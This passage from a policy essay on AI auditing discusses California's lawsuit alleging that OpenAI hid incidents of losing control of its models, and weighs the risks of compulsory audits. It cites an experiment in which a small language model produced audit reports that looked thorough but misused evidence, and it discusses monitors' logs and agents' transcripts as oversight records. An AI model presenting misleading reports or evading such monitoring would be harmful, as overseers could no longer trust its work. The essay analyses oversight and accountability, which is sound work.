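It is less clear whether the suit accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents from the public. According to Associated Press, the complaint states that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", which alleges concealment in general but doesn't identify a hidden incident. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the 80 incidents outnumber those that OpenAI had made public or outsiders had found, and that the company stonewalled the investigation.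 Pravda.ru is a weak source, and neither Associated Press nor AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions either claim. If the claim about the number is right, the state's questions revealed incidents that OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed.

OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

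The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices, and either order could cost far more.

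### Could compulsion backfire?

Compulsory audits could become a formality, with companies buying the cheapest report that satisfies the law and auditors supplying it to win repeat business. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning from an expert survey that evaluators who see only material the developer has picked would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". There is some evidence for these concerns from Europe. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* cites critics of the first audits under the Digital Services Act, who found that formal reports can be weak when nobody has specified the audit criteria or the relevant evidence.

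The paper's experiment shows that a poor report can look thorough. A small language model wrote reports on 60 policy passages, using evidence that belonged to a different case. It cited nearly ten pieces of evidence per report, compared with about four when it had only relevant evidence from the passage. In 39 of the 60 reports, it was mostly right about the passage but badly misused the evidence, and only three of those reports warned that the evidence was weak. Human auditors may be more careful, but a regulator could not tell whether they were by counting citations or completed checklists.

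In accounting, the PCAOB addresses this problem by inspecting audit firms' work, and it can fine or bar them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. These measures would not eliminate perfunctory audits, which persist in accounting too, as EY's failure to write to a bank in Singapore shows. Compulsory audits would still help, because developers with the most to hide can decline voluntary ones, and even a mediocre audit produces a signed statement that a court can later test.

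Compulsion might also lead staff to write less down. An engineer who knows that a regulator can read her messages may voice a worry about a monitor in person instead of writing it down. This would hurt the company's own safety work as well as the auditors'. There is a precedent in Epic Games's antitrust case against Google. Google had let employees' internal chats delete automatically after 24 hours despite a legal duty to preserve evidence. In 2023 the judge told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury, which also had plenty of other evidence, found against the company.

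Under the PCAOB's rules on scope limitations, an auditor can also qualify or disclaim her opinion if evidence once existed but is missing because of management's policy on keeping records. This discourages a company from deleting messages, but it doesn't address unrecorded conversations. Auditors can reduce the harm by relying more on automatic records, such as agents' transcripts and monitors' logs, and by letting engineers speak in confidence. A law could also treat an honest note of a problem, made at the time, as evidence of good management, so that writing it protects both the engineer and the company.

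Developers will object most strongly that these rules punish legitimate secrecy. A developer may refuse to hand over logs because they contain customers' medical questions or instructions for making a weapon. If everyone assumes the worst, the developer suffers for being careful. A disclaimer is fairer, because the auditor says only that she doesn't know whether the missing logs are bad. But readers may still draw their own conclusions, and an insurer that requires a clean opinion won't care why the developer lacks one.

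The better protection for an honest developer is a safe way to show the material, such as letting a vetted expert read it on site and report only a conclusion. Offering this also makes a refusal more informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 developers refuse to hand over their logs and 40 of them are hiding incidents. An auditor then offers them all the on-site reading, which 90 percent of the honest developers accept but only 20 percent of the others. That leaves 38 developers that refuse again, and 32 of them, or 84 percent, are hiding incidents. Some secrets may be too dangerous to show even to one expert. But if an arbitrator has confirmed that the alternative was reasonable, the auditor can hold a second refusal against a developer with far less risk of punishing an honest one.
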